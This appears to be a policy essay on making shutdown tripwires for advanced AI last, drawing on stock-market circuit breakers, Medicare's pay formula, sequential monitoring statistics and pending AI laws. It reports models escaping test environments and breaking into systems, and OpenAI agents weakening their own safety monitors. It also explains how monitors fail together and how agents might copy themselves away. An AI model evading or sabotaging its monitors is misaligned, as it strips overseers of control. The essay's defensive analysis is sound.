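On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping its general promise, Anthropic announced a delay to its next model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had pushed back the model's training by at least six weeks to improve its alignment and protection from theft. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described the six weeks as a delay to the model's release. Amodei also said that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse filters weren't good enough for more capable ones, and had limited its own employees' use of one model.

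The company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. This is some evidence against the fear that a developer can't afford to stop alone. But a planned six-week delay costs much less than an open-ended one, and a single day's trading is weak evidence about lost customers.

The timing partly fits the prediction that triggers tighten after a harm becomes public. During the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies escaped their test environments, and some broke into real systems. By September, both Anthropic and OpenAI had reported slowing some training to improve safety. But Amodei said no incident had prompted the November decision.

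In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still opposes a general halt to AI development, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, but he argues that developers now need to slow down. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic is encouraging others to race while offering safety standards that are far too low.

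The November delay shows that a developer can pause without a binding rule. But Anthropic chose when the delay would start and how long it would last, and its rule for ending the delay is vague. Amodei said the company might extend it if it was "not satisfied" with its progress by January, but he didn't name a test result that would decide this.

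## Stock-exchange halts that lasted and budget triggers that did not

If only one stock exchange stopped trading during a crash, it would lose customers to exchanges that stayed open, much as AI developers fear losing ground if they pause alone. The United States avoids this with a rule that stops every exchange at once, and some version of it has been in force since 1988. China introduced a similar rule in January 2016 and dropped it after four trading days. A third trigger, a formula that cut American doctors' pay when spending on their services ran too high, took effect once before Congress began overriding it. All three triggers come from outside AI and have detailed public records of who changed them and why.

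### How the US halts work

Traders call these halts market-wide circuit breakers. They depend on how far the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, has fallen since the previous day's close.

| Fall in the index | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. to the 4 p.m. close |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes | Trading continues |
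| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

A computer checks the index every second. When the index crosses a threshold, the exchanges stop trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds and about 900,000 options, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges prepared with advisers from trading and investment firms. Nobody has to approve the halt. After 15 minutes, the exchange that lists each share starts an auction to set a new price, and trading resumes, again without anyone's approval.

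Staff at CME, the Chicago exchange for S&P 500 futures, still stop trading by hand after hearing about the stock-market halt on a conference call. In March 2020 this took about a minute each time, and traders bought and sold about 4,400 contracts in the meantime.

### Moving the thresholds in both directions

The exchanges created the rule after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987. They first set the thresholds at 250 and 400 points, which were then falls of 12% and 19%. By July 1996, share prices had risen so much that the same point drops were falls of only 4.5% and 7%. The fixed thresholds had therefore made the trigger stricter, unlike U.S. Bank's fixed quota of alerts, which had loosened its trigger as the bank grew.

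The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points early in 1997, but these were still too low. On 27 October, a 4.5% fall in the Dow triggered the first halt under the rule, which lasted half an hour. Trading resumed at 3:06 p.m., and by 3:30 the Dow had fallen 7%, which closed the market for the day. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the exchanges, noted that the Dow had fallen by 4.5% on 11 earlier days since 1945. They saw little sign that the market had been running out of buyers.

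The exchanges loosened the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30% in 1998. These proved too loose in May 2010, when the market fell 9% within minutes and recovered without a halt. In 2012 the SEC approved the present thresholds and 15-minute halts as a pilot. The rule has therefore lasted partly because the exchanges kept changing it, sometimes making halts less likely and sometimes more likely.

### Four halts in March 2020

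The new thresholds had no effect until the COVID-19 pandemic, when the index fell by 7% on four of eight consecutive trading days.

| Date | Halt began | Largest fall that day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | 12.2% | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

On 16 March, trading halted one second after the market opened. After the first halt, some members of an industry task force had questioned stopping trading so early in the day. The task force considered starting the rule at 9:45 or using a higher threshold for the first 15 minutes. Its members' doubts faded as traders got used to the halts, and it kept the rule because the first minutes are often the most volatile.

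The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The SEC agreed only that they had caused no harm, in its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022). Prices swung less after the halts, but they usually swing less as the morning goes on. Three of the halts also came within six minutes of the opening, which left too little earlier trading for a comparison.

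The SEC made the rule permanent in March 2022 without changing the thresholds or the length of the halts. The other changes concerned futures, testing and review.

- CME widened its overnight limit on falls in S&P 500 futures from 5% to 7%, to match the first threshold for shares. It also now reopens futures five minutes before shares, so traders have a better idea of what shares are worth.
- Firms that are important to the market's operation must take part in a test of the halts every year.
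- The exchanges must report to the SEC within six months of any halt.
- They must also review any fall of more than 5%, even if it doesn't cause a halt. This resembles the below-threshold testing that U.S. Bank abandoned.

The first section's reasoning doesn't easily explain why a trigger would survive for decades without visible benefits. The US halts come close to being such a case, because after more than thirty years the SEC still couldn't establish that they calm markets. They probably lasted because they interrupted trading so little that nobody had much to gain from removing them, and keeping them therefore required little proof. According to the Working Group, the S&P 500 had fallen by 7% during a day only 16 times since 1962. Between 2012 and 2022, the four halts took up one hour out of roughly 16,000 hours of trading.

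### China's halts last four trading days

Chinese shares fell by 45% between June and August 2015. The country's securities regulator responded with trading halts based on the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies. A 5% rise or fall in the index would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would stop it for the rest of the day.

On 4 January 2016, the first trading day under the rule, the index was down 5% at 1:12 p.m. The loss reached 7% at 1:33, less than seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January the loss reached 5% at 9:42 a.m. and, after the halt, took only a minute to reach 7%, DW reported. Investors could trade for only 14 minutes that day, China's shortest trading day on record, according to the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China's stock markets?* (2016).

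The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Its spokesman said the halts had done more harm than good, though they weren't the main reason for the slump. Analysts and investors thought the thresholds were too low and too close together, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016).

In China, after a halt at 5%, the index had to fall only another 2.1% to reach the 7% threshold that closed the market for the day. In the United States, after a halt at 7%, the index has to fall another 14% to close the market for the day. Under China's thresholds, the US market would probably have closed early on all four days in March 2020. China's thresholds were also very close to the 4.5% and 7% that the United States had found too strict in 1997.

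### Do halts make traders rush to sell?

Many commentators believed that the halts had spread panic. Economists call this the magnet effect. As prices fall toward the threshold for a halt, traders hurry to sell before trading stops, and their sales push prices down to the threshold. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994.

Suppose a fund has to sell a large holding today. Selling half now and half later gets a better price and saves $1,000 if the market stays open. If the market closes first, the fund is left with half its shares overnight, at a cost of $4,000. Waiting makes sense only while

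```
(1 − p) × $1,000 > p × $4,000
```

where *p* is the chance of a closure. The fund should therefore wait if *p* is below 20% and sell everything at once if it is higher. If a halt lasted only 15 minutes and cost the fund $250, it should wait unless the chance of a halt exceeded 80%. The theory therefore predicts a stronger rush before a long halt than before a short one.

Xiang and Lu (2023), in *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets*, analysed over 30 million observations of Chinese share trading and found that prices tended to keep falling as the market neared a threshold for a halt. The effect was larger for the day-long halt than for the 15-minute one.

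Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, found a narrower effect in Chinese index futures. As the index neared a threshold, further price falls became no more likely and ordinary volatility didn't rise, but sudden price jumps became more common. More traders wanted to trade immediately, while the supply of offers stayed about the same. Because a steep fall might produce jumps anyway, they also examined a period without the rule that included a move large enough to have triggered a halt. In that period, getting closer to the threshold made no difference to jumps.

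This is fairly good evidence, but both studies depend on the same four halts on two days. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) adds a mathematical model in which volatility rises sharply near a threshold, and supporting data.

In the US in 2020, by contrast, the S&P 500 fell by 6.07% on 11 March without reaching the 7% threshold, and by 12.18% on 16 March without reaching the 13% threshold. The Working Group took this as a sign that the thresholds weren't drawing prices towards them. Two near misses are weak evidence, since a magnet effect would make a halt more likely but not certain. Better evidence comes from researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges, who found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the four halts. However, the federation represents the exchanges that run such halts, so it has an interest in the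 answer.

The Chinese and American findings are compatible. An investor in New York who failed to sell before the market reached the first threshold had to wait 15 minutes, while one in Shanghai who failed to sell before it reached the second had to wait until the next day.

### Congress overrides Medicare's pay formula 17 times

Medicare is the US government's health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. In 1997 Congress adopted a three-step formula, the sustainable growth rate, to control what Medicare spent on doctors.

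1. Officials set a spending target that grew with the number of patients, doctors' fees and the economy.
2. They compared all spending since April 1996 with the total target for the same period.
3. If spending was over the target, the formula reduced the next year's fees for every doctor, and it kept doing so until the total was back in line.

At first, spending stayed below the target and fees rose. In 2002, the formula cut fees by 4.8%. Congress passed 17 laws between 2003 and April 2014 to prevent further cuts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015). It needed five laws for 2010 alone, two of which lasted only a month.

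| Year | Cut under the formula | What happened to fees |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 4.8% | Fell 4.8% |
| 2003 | 4.4% | Rose 1.4% |
| 2007 | 5.0% | Stayed the same |
| January 2008 | 10.1% | Rose 0.5% |
| January 2010 | 21.3% | Stayed the same until June, then rose 2.2% |
| 2012 | 27.4% | Stayed the same |
| January 2014 | 20.1% | Rose 0.5% |

The cuts grew because each override kept fees up, which moved spending further above the target. From 2006, each override law also required the next cut to be calculated as if the override had never happened. If the formula requires a 5% cut every year, the next cut is about 10% after Congress skips one and about 23% after it skips four in a row. Each override therefore made it harder to let the formula take effect the following year.

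Repeal was difficult because Congress's budget office had to assume that the cuts in the law would happen, so cancelling them counted as new spending. In 2012 the office estimated that freezing fees for one year would cost $18.5 billion over the decade, while freezing them for ten years would cost $273 billion. Temporary overrides looked much cheaper, although Congress had to keep passing new ones.

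The formula also cut pay without regard to who had caused the overspending. If a doctor billed Medicare $10,000 for unnecessary tests and the formula later recovered the money equally from 500,000 doctors, that doctor would lose two cents. A doctor who ordered fewer tests would get the same percentage cut as everyone else. The trigger could therefore lower pay for doctors as a group while giving each of them almost no reason to order fewer tests.

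The formula could also keep cutting doctors' pay after spending had slowed. By early 2013, spending had been below the yearly targets for three years, but the formula still required a cut of about 20% in January 2014 because of old overruns. The cut might also have hurt patients if doctors had stopped accepting them, which the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Physician Payment Updates and the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) System* describes as a growing concern. But it would have saved money for taxpayers and for patients, whose premiums cover about a quarter of the programme's costs for doctors and other outpatient care.

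Congress was therefore probably right to override cuts of 20% or more. It could cancel a cut by passing an ordinary law, and doctors had a strong reason to lobby for such a law before every deadline. Each taxpayer would have saved much less from a cut than each doctor would have lost.

The formula still had some effect. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), which campaigns for lower deficits, calculated that Congress had offset 98% of the cost of the overrides since 2004 with savings elsewhere, mostly in health care. CRFB's *The Sustainable Growth Rate* (2015) estimates these savings at $165 billion, though it notes that some were gimmicks and that the money often came ten years later. The overrides also kept increases in doctors' pay below inflation, according to Brookings' *A primer on Medicare physician payment reform and the SGR*. In practice, Congress could always override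 the formula, but it had to decide to do so and usually find the money.

In April 2015 Congress repealed the formula, just as it was about to cut fees by 21%. The American Thoracic Society (2015) reported that the Senate vote was 92 to 8. Doctors instead got small fixed increases and a new system that ties part of their pay to quality.

### Why did only one of the three last?

| | US halts since 2012 | China's halts | Medicare formula |
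|---|---|---|---|
| How often it triggered | Four days in ten years, all in one month | Two of four trading days | Almost every year from 2002 |
| What a stop cost | 15 minutes of trading | Most of a trading day, at worst | A 4.8% pay cut, later more than 20% |
| Restart | Automatic | Automatic | Only after spending returned to the target |
| Who could cancel it | The exchanges, with the SEC's approval | The regulator, overnight | Congress, by passing a law |
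| Did rivals stop too? | Yes | Yes | Yes, fees fell for all doctors |
| Outcome | Permanent since 2022 | Suspended | Overridden 17 times, then repealed |

All three triggers applied equally to rivals, so equal treatment can't explain why only one lasted. Equal treatment may still be necessary, since a halt on one exchange alone would have had little effect. An automatic restart wasn't enough to make a trigger last either, because China's had one. Requiring a vote of both houses of Congress to cancel the Medicare cuts did little to protect them. After March 2020, the exchanges asked the SEC to make the US halts permanent, though they could have asked it to weaken them.

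The trading time lost to each halt seems to have mattered more than how often halts happened. Between 9 and 18 March 2020, US halts took effect on half of trading days, the same proportion as in China. But they took up only about 2% of trading time over those eight trading days, while China's took up about a third over four.

Three cases can't prove this, because they differ in too many other ways. American traders had traded under some form of the rule for three decades, while Chinese traders had no experience of it and included far more individual investors. A cut in pay is also very different from a pause in trading.

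Comparing two cases within the United States removes some of these differences. In October 1997 two halts in one day, the second of which closed the market early, led the exchanges to loosen their thresholds within six months. In March 2020 15-minute halts on four days led to no change in the thresholds. This suggests that people tolerate short halts better, but the 1997 halts also came after smaller falls, when there was less reason to stop trading. To separate the two explanations, an exchange would have to shorten its halts without changing its thresholds.

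## How tripwires for advanced AI could be made to last

The US market halts have stayed in force partly because each one pauses trading for only 15 minutes. A tripwire for an advanced AI system is harder to keep in place, because a stop may cost the system's owner millions of dollars, the disaster it guards against may never have happened before, and the system may be able to interfere with the tripwire. Developers have tried few of the possible remedies on AI, so much of the evidence comes from statistics and from failures in other industries.

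### Tests that allow for repeated checking

Suppose a company checks an AI system every hour and stops it after a bad result. If each check has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the company should expect about nine false stops over the 8,760 hours in a year. To keep the chance of even one false stop a year below 10%, the false-positive rate could be at most about 1 in 83,000.

Ordinary statistical tests don't account for repeated checks. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a standard test with a 10% error rate. When they ran it once on each set of data, it was wrong about as often as intended. When they reran it after every new observation, the share of runs with at least one error quickly passed 10%.

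A sequential test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs. One way to build one is to bet imaginary money against the claim that the system is fine. Suppose staff inspect one of an AI agent's tasks every hour. The agent normally breaks a rule in 1% of tasks, and the company wants to know if that rises to 3%. The test starts with $1.

1. If the agent broke a rule, the test multiplies its money by 0.03 / 0.01 = 3.
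2. If the agent didn't, the test multiplies its money by 0.97 / 0.99, or about 0.98.
3. If the money reaches $100, the company stops the agent.

While the agent still breaks rules 1% of the time, these bets are fair, so on average the test neither gains nor loses money. If it had a 5% chance of ever reaching $100, it could quit at that point and end up with at least $5 on average, which is impossible with fair bets and a $1 stake. The chance of reaching $100 therefore can't exceed 1%. This is Ville's inequality, which in general form is

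```
P(money ever reaches c times the stake) ≤ 1 / c
```

The drawback is that a small rise in violations can take months to detect, although five violations in the first 48 tasks would be enough to stop the agent.

| Actual rate of violations | Average number of hourly checks before the stop | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,300 to 2,900 | 3 to 4 months |
| 3% | 350 to 430 | 15 to 18 days |
| 10% | 50 to 62 | 2 to 3 days |

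*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) gives a similar result for a different test, which takes longer on average to detect smaller increases in harm.

A long period of good behaviour makes the delay longer. After 1,000 checks of a healthy agent, the test would typically have about a hundredth of a cent left. If violations then rose to 3%, it would need about 700 extra checks to recover its losses. A company can avoid this by starting a new bet at every check, but it must then accept an occasional false stop. If checks are hourly and false stops are on average at least 20,000 checks apart, the company would have one every two years or so, which most owners could probably tolerate.

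Podkopaev and Ramdas's own method also avoids alarms over harmless changes. It estimates a model's error rate before release, keeps a cautious running estimate of the current rate, and raises an alarm only if the increase exceeds a chosen tolerance. They tried it on software that reads handwritten digits. Blurring the images or drawing zigzags over them didn't consistently make the software much worse, but shifting the digits did, though a person would barely notice the shift. A monitor that reacted to any unusual image would have raised needless alarms over the blurring and zigzags.

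Later methods detect harmful changes faster. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) bet on how surprising each new case is compared with earlier ones. In tests on three datasets, their method detected a harmful change after an average of 115 to 192 observations, while a version of Podkopaev and Ramdas's test with the same 1% limit on false alarms took 475 to 813. Podkopaev and Ramdas had objected that tests of surprise can't easily distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. *WATCH* partly answers this by adjusting to mild changes in the inputs. But such guarantees hold only under stated conditions, and early versions of the paper left out an assumption that one of its theorems needed.

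All these tests require someone to establish, for at least some cases, whether the system did something wrong, which may take an expert hours. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce this work by having another model judge most cases and people judge a sample to correct the model's bias. Suppose the model judges 4% of 10,000 sessions harmful. In a separate sample of 200 sessions, the model finds 9 harmful (4.5%) and people find 10 (5%). Adding the difference of 0.5 percentage points to the model's 4% gives a corrected estimate of 4.5%. The limit on false alarms holds even if the model judges poorly, but it then saves less work.

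A simpler trigger may be enough to stop a single conversation. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) sets one fixed threshold using past conversations that people had labelled. With 999 safe conversations and a 1% limit on false alarms, for example, the threshold may flag at most nine of them. This worked about as well as more elaborate sequential tests and raised alarms earlier. But the 1% applies to each conversation, so a service with a million safe conversations a day could wrongly stop about 10,000 of them. The method suits a minor action, such as cutting off an answer. A trigger that shuts down the whole system needs a limit on false alarms over its entire life.

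Neither kind of test can make up for a weak signal. When Schirmer and colleagues used a classifier trained for the task, the monitor caught nearly all harmful outputs. With a general-purpose classifier on a different set of conversations, it caught less than 80%. A false-alarm guarantee also puts no limit on misses, since a trigger that never fires would satisfy it.

### Two votes out of three

Another way to reduce false stops is to install several sensors and act only if most of them agree. Suppose an AI system has three monitors, each with a 1% false-positive rate and a 5% chance of missing a real danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two raise a false alarm together is

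```
3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.0298%
```

The same calculation with 5% gives a miss rate of about 0.7%. Voting therefore reduces both kinds of error, whereas moving a single threshold reduces one but increases the other.

| Rule for stopping the system | False-positive rate | Miss rate | False stops a year with hourly checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 1% | 5% | 88 |
| Any one of three | 3% | 0.01% | 260 |
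| All three | 0.0001% | 14% | Under 0.01 |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% | 2.6 |
| Two of three, with a fifth of errors shared | 0.22% | 1.5% | 19 |

The last row assumes that one in five of each monitor's errors has a cause that affects all three at once. False stops are then about seven times as common as with independent monitors, because voting can't filter out errors that all three make together. If all the errors were shared, three monitors would be no better than one.

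AI monitors are likely to share many errors. Three classifiers built from the same language model, or trained on the same examples, will tend to misread the same unusual requests. An attacker can also keep trying until one prompt gets past all three. A better set would use different kinds of evidence, such as the text the model writes, the internal calculations behind it, and a record of network connections kept on a separate machine. The company should then measure how often the monitors fail together, because multiplying their separate error rates would assume that their errors are independent.

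### Stops that people can live with

Some false stops will remain, so they also need to cause little disruption. A graded response limits the disruption by starting with a mild restriction and becoming stricter as evidence of a problem grows. A company might first slow an agent down, then cut off its internet access, and shut it down only if the signs get worse.

Suppose a false shutdown costs $10 million and missing a real danger costs $1 billion. If shutdown is the only option, the cost rule in the first section justifies it when the probability of danger exceeds about 1%. Now suppose the company can also slow the agent down, which costs $200,000 and prevents half the damage.

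| Probability of danger | With shutdown only | With a slowdown available |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.04% | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| 0.04% to 1% | Do nothing | Slow down |
| 1% to 1.9% | Shut down | Slow down |
| Over 1.9% | Shut down | Shut down |

The company now acts on much weaker evidence but shuts the AI down less often. The mild response could end up replacing the strong one, as it did when Meta charged a rule-breaking advertiser more instead of suspending it. A slowdown could also come too late, because an agent may need only minutes to copy itself to outside computers. The rules should therefore specify in advance which signs trigger an immediate shutdown.

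The short halts used by stock exchanges are harder to copy for AI. A market can reopen automatically because traders have had time to think, but a faulty AI system will still be faulty after 15 minutes. A company could instead make a brief pause turn into a full shutdown unless a reviewer clears it in time. This only works with enough reviewers, as Waymo found during the San Francisco blackout.

Restarts need practice too. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that government-ordered shutdowns could interrupt businesses that depend on the models. By rehearsing, a company can learn which customers a shutdown would disrupt and whether an older model could take over. In June 2026, Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 for everyone because it couldn't restrict the model by nationality, a problem that a rehearsal might have revealed earlier. However, staff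 who have sat through many drills may assume that a real stop is another drill.

### Bypasses that expire

People sometimes have good reason to switch a trigger off, such as to repair a broken sensor, but they may then fail to switch it back on. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, still hadn't restored its driving licence check six months after turning it off.

IEC 61511, an international standard for automatic shutdown systems in plants such as refineries, lets a plant keep running while a safety function is bypassed only if other measures cover the risk. A similar rule for an AI tripwire could require five things.

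- A named person approves the bypass and gives a reason.
- It covers only the faulty part or the affected users.
- Another safeguard, such as human review, takes over.
- It ends at a fixed time, when the trigger switches itself back on.
- A log that the approver can't edit records all of this.

The log would also show how much protection the trigger still provides. If a trigger catches 95% of dangerous events when it is on but is off a fifth of the time, it catches only 76% overall, and fewer if people tend to switch it off during the riskiest work.

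Congress kept renewing its temporary overrides of Medicare's pay formula, which is a strong argument against relying on expiry dates. When an override expires, people have to decide again, but they can make the same decision. Each renewal should therefore be harder to get than the last. The first might need a manager's approval, the second the board's, and the third a report on what the trigger would have caught while it was off. If the report shows that the trigger would have caught nothing important, the company should remove it openly.

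### Showing outsiders what falls below the threshold

A company can find out what its trigger misses by checking cases just under the threshold, but U.S. Bank stopped doing this when the results were inconvenient. Reporting the results to an outside body would make it harder for a company to quietly stop checking.

The sample has to be large enough to rule out an unacceptable rate of harmful cases. If reviewers examine *n* randomly chosen cases and find nothing harmful, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful cases is below about 3 / *n*. After 300 clean cases, the rate could still be as high as 1%, which may be good enough for a spam filter. But if missing a dangerous case is 10,000 times as bad as a false stop, the company needs to know whether the rate is below 1 in 10,000, which would take about 30,000 clean cases.

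Reporting to an outside body can also fail. U.S. Bank's regulator received some of the bank's test results but not the reason for its caps. A company that must report bad results has a motive to choose easy cases or test less often. The outside body should therefore choose the sample and the date, and the company should have to explain any change to the threshold. Developers will object that the cases contain customers' private data or instructions for making weapons. That is a fair reason to have a few vetted people examine the cases on the company's premises and to publish only the totals.

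### Who may restart the system

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described three kinds of monitoring for tripwires in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which is about AI far more capable than people.

- Behaviour: a detector notices an attempt to break out. For example, the programmers could install a fake internet connection that shuts the system down if the AI tries to use it.
- Ability: frequent automatic tests measure the AI's skills, and the system slows or pauses if they improve unexpectedly fast or come close to a dangerous level.
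- Content: a monitor examines the AI's internal processes, and a change in how the AI represents its final goals could trigger a shutdown and review.

After a stop, the programmers can study the recordings and change the AI or its surroundings before they restart it. If the problem is fundamental enough, they can abandon the project. Bostrom warned that a tripwire's value depends on how people respond when it fires. If impatient managers switch the AI back on unchanged, or make a token change that keeps the tripwire from firing next time, then "no safety has been gained", even if the tripwire worked perfectly.

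A superficial change can easily look like a repair. Suppose an agent attempts something forbidden in 1 of every 1,000 tasks. After a stop, the developer adjusts the agent and runs 500 more tasks without a forbidden attempt. Even if the adjustment did nothing, there was a 61% chance of that result. The developer would need about 3,000 clean tasks to reduce the chance to 5%. The agent may also have learned to avoid the trap that caught it, so some tests should use traps the developer hasn't seen.

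A good reset rule would therefore state in advance what evidence permits a restart, and give the decision to someone who gains nothing from a restart. Anthropic's delay in November 2026 had neither feature, since the company could decide for itself whether it was satisfied. The decision could go to a regulator, or to an outside panel that has a fixed budget and whose members the company can't dismiss.

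The best objection to letting a panel with no stake in restarting make the decision is that it also loses nothing by waiting. In California, people with genuine claims went without benefits while waiting for a slow state agency to verify them. A deadline helps. The panel might have five days to permit a restart or explain in writing what evidence is missing. If it misses the deadline, the decision should pass to a higher body, because an automatic restart would reward a developer for swamping the panel with paperwork.

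### What the law requires

A developer that sets its own tripwire can remove it, as Anthropic did with most of its promise to pause. A law could prevent this and also bind competitors, much as the US market halts bind every exchange. As of early December 2026, no law in the table below set a danger level at which an AI developer must automatically stop.

| Law | Status | Does it require a stop? |
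|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | In a House committee | Only if the government orders one after an incident |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | No, but developers must follow their own published safety framework |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 | No, it mainly requires disclosure |
| AI Act (European Union) | In force, with duties starting in stages | Sometimes, and regulators can have a model withdrawn |

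The *AI Kill Switch Act* is the bill that deals most directly with stopping AI systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the US Congress on 23 July 2026. It would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if their operator offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The operator would have to keep the ability to cut off users, stop the model from producing answers and shut it down completely.

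The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these actions in proportion to the danger, but only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Ten deaths or $100 million of damage from unintended behaviour would qualify. So would several things that may happen before anyone is hurt, including an AI system resisting a shutdown, hiding its abilities from a monitor or pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend.

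The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to court, but asking the department wouldn't suspend the order. The bill has no rule on when the system may restart or what the company must first prove, though Bostrom thought this question decisive.

A company that defied an order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day. The maximum fine would be about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earned $500 million a year from its models, but only about 15% of the daily revenue of one that earned $50 billion. The larger company might find it cheaper to pay than to stop. The department could also ask the Attorney General to go to court, which would probably worry a large company more than the fine.

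The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach that prompted the bill began in such a test and involved an unreleased model. In that breach, an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment but doesn't define other structured testing, so lawyers could argue about whether the exemption still applies once an agent has left the test environment. It would be simpler to exempt only what stays inside the test environment.

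Supporters quoted by Rep. Lieu's office say no law now guarantees that the largest developers can shut down a malfunctioning system. One compares the bill to the brakes that allow a car to go fast. That comparison supports requiring a shutdown capability, which has little downside while unused. The power to order a shutdown is riskier, because a mistaken order could disrupt hospitals or power companies that rely on the model. The bill directs the department to consider this danger to critical infrastructure, along with backup systems and earlier versions of the model, when it writes the rules.

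California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and it lets the state fine them up to $1 million for breaking their own framework. A promise to pause therefore has some legal force if it is in the framework. But the developer can amend the framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons, and the risk of a fine gives a cautious lawyer a reason to leave the pause out.

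New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that forbade the release of models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have been a legal tripwire, but the governor signed the act only after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's law.

The EU's AI Act goes furthest of the laws already passed. People overseeing a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. A provider that believes such a system breaks the rules must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. The European Commission can also tell the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it, and can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for refusing. The Act scheduled these powers to begin in August 2026. Officials must decide to use them, which could take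 far longer than an agent needs to do damage.

Legislatures can loosen triggers too. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that one of the bill's sponsors proposed in November to let states keep stronger rules, but had not yet published the new text. Lieu wants Congress to pass his own bill before the session ends in January.

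### Setting a threshold for something that has never happened

Nobody has a set of AI catastrophes to calibrate tripwires against, whereas banks can compare their alerts with confirmed crimes and hospitals can compare theirs with cases of sepsis. By the same rule of 3 / *n*, ten years without a catastrophe would still be consistent with a yearly risk of almost 30%.

A developer can measure a trigger's false-positive rate on ordinary traffic, since nearly all of it is harmless. It can estimate the detection rate by planting imitation dangers, as Bostrom suggested with his fake internet connection. If the trigger catches 48 of 50, its true detection rate for dangers of that kind is probably between about 86% and 99%. The developer still has to guess the base rate of real dangers.

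A developer can then work backwards and ask how likely a catastrophe would have to be for the tripwire to be worth its cost. Suppose the tripwire causes one false stop a year at a cost of $10 million, and would prevent 90% of catastrophes that each cost $100 billion. It pays for itself if

```
yearly chance of catastrophe > $10 million / (0.9 × $100 billion) = about 1 in 9,000
```

Experts who disagree about whether the risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 can therefore agree to install the tripwire. They would disagree about a stricter setting that caused 50 false stops a year, because it would be justified only if the yearly risk were more than about 1 in 180. This suggests first setting a limit on false stops, then choosing the most sensitive threshold that stays within it.

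The 90% figure is the weak point, because planted dangers resemble the ones their designers imagined, and a real catastrophe may start in a way nobody thought of. Near misses help because they include surprises. But a developer that must stop after reporting a near miss has a reason not to recognise one, just as a promise to pause discourages it from declaring a model dangerous. Very large damage estimates can justify almost any restriction, so the people whom false stops would harm should be able to challenge those estimates.

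### Agents that interfere with their monitors

In most of the earlier cases, the people or machines being monitored couldn't change the trigger's settings. An AI agent that writes software for its developer may have access to the code that monitors it. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring in two cases.

A developer can keep the monitor, its log and the off switch on computers that the agent has no permission to change. It can also make the agent's access expire, for example every ten minutes, unless a working monitor renews it. An agent that disabled the monitor would then soon lose its own access. Without this arrangement, a broken monitor looks the same as one that has detected nothing.

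The drawback is that every fault in the monitor stops the agent, which brings back the problem of false stops. A monitor that failed in 0.1% of hours would cause about nine stops a year even if every alarm were correct. A second monitor on separate equipment could take over during a fault. Engineers will still be tempted to give the agent permissions that last longer, which should count as a bypass.

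Bostrom doubted that any tripwire could contain a full superintelligence, because it might find a way around it. He thought tripwires were most useful during development. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to his book, quotes the reviewer Brian Clegg, who thought Bostrom had paid too little attention to simple measures such as cutting off the electricity. That would work against an AI confined to one building, but not after the AI had copied itself elsewhere, so the tripwire has to act before then. *Superintelligence 13* also raises the objection that tripwires may only delay the problem, because someone less careful can build an AI without them. The delay could still be valuable if developers use it to find a better solution.

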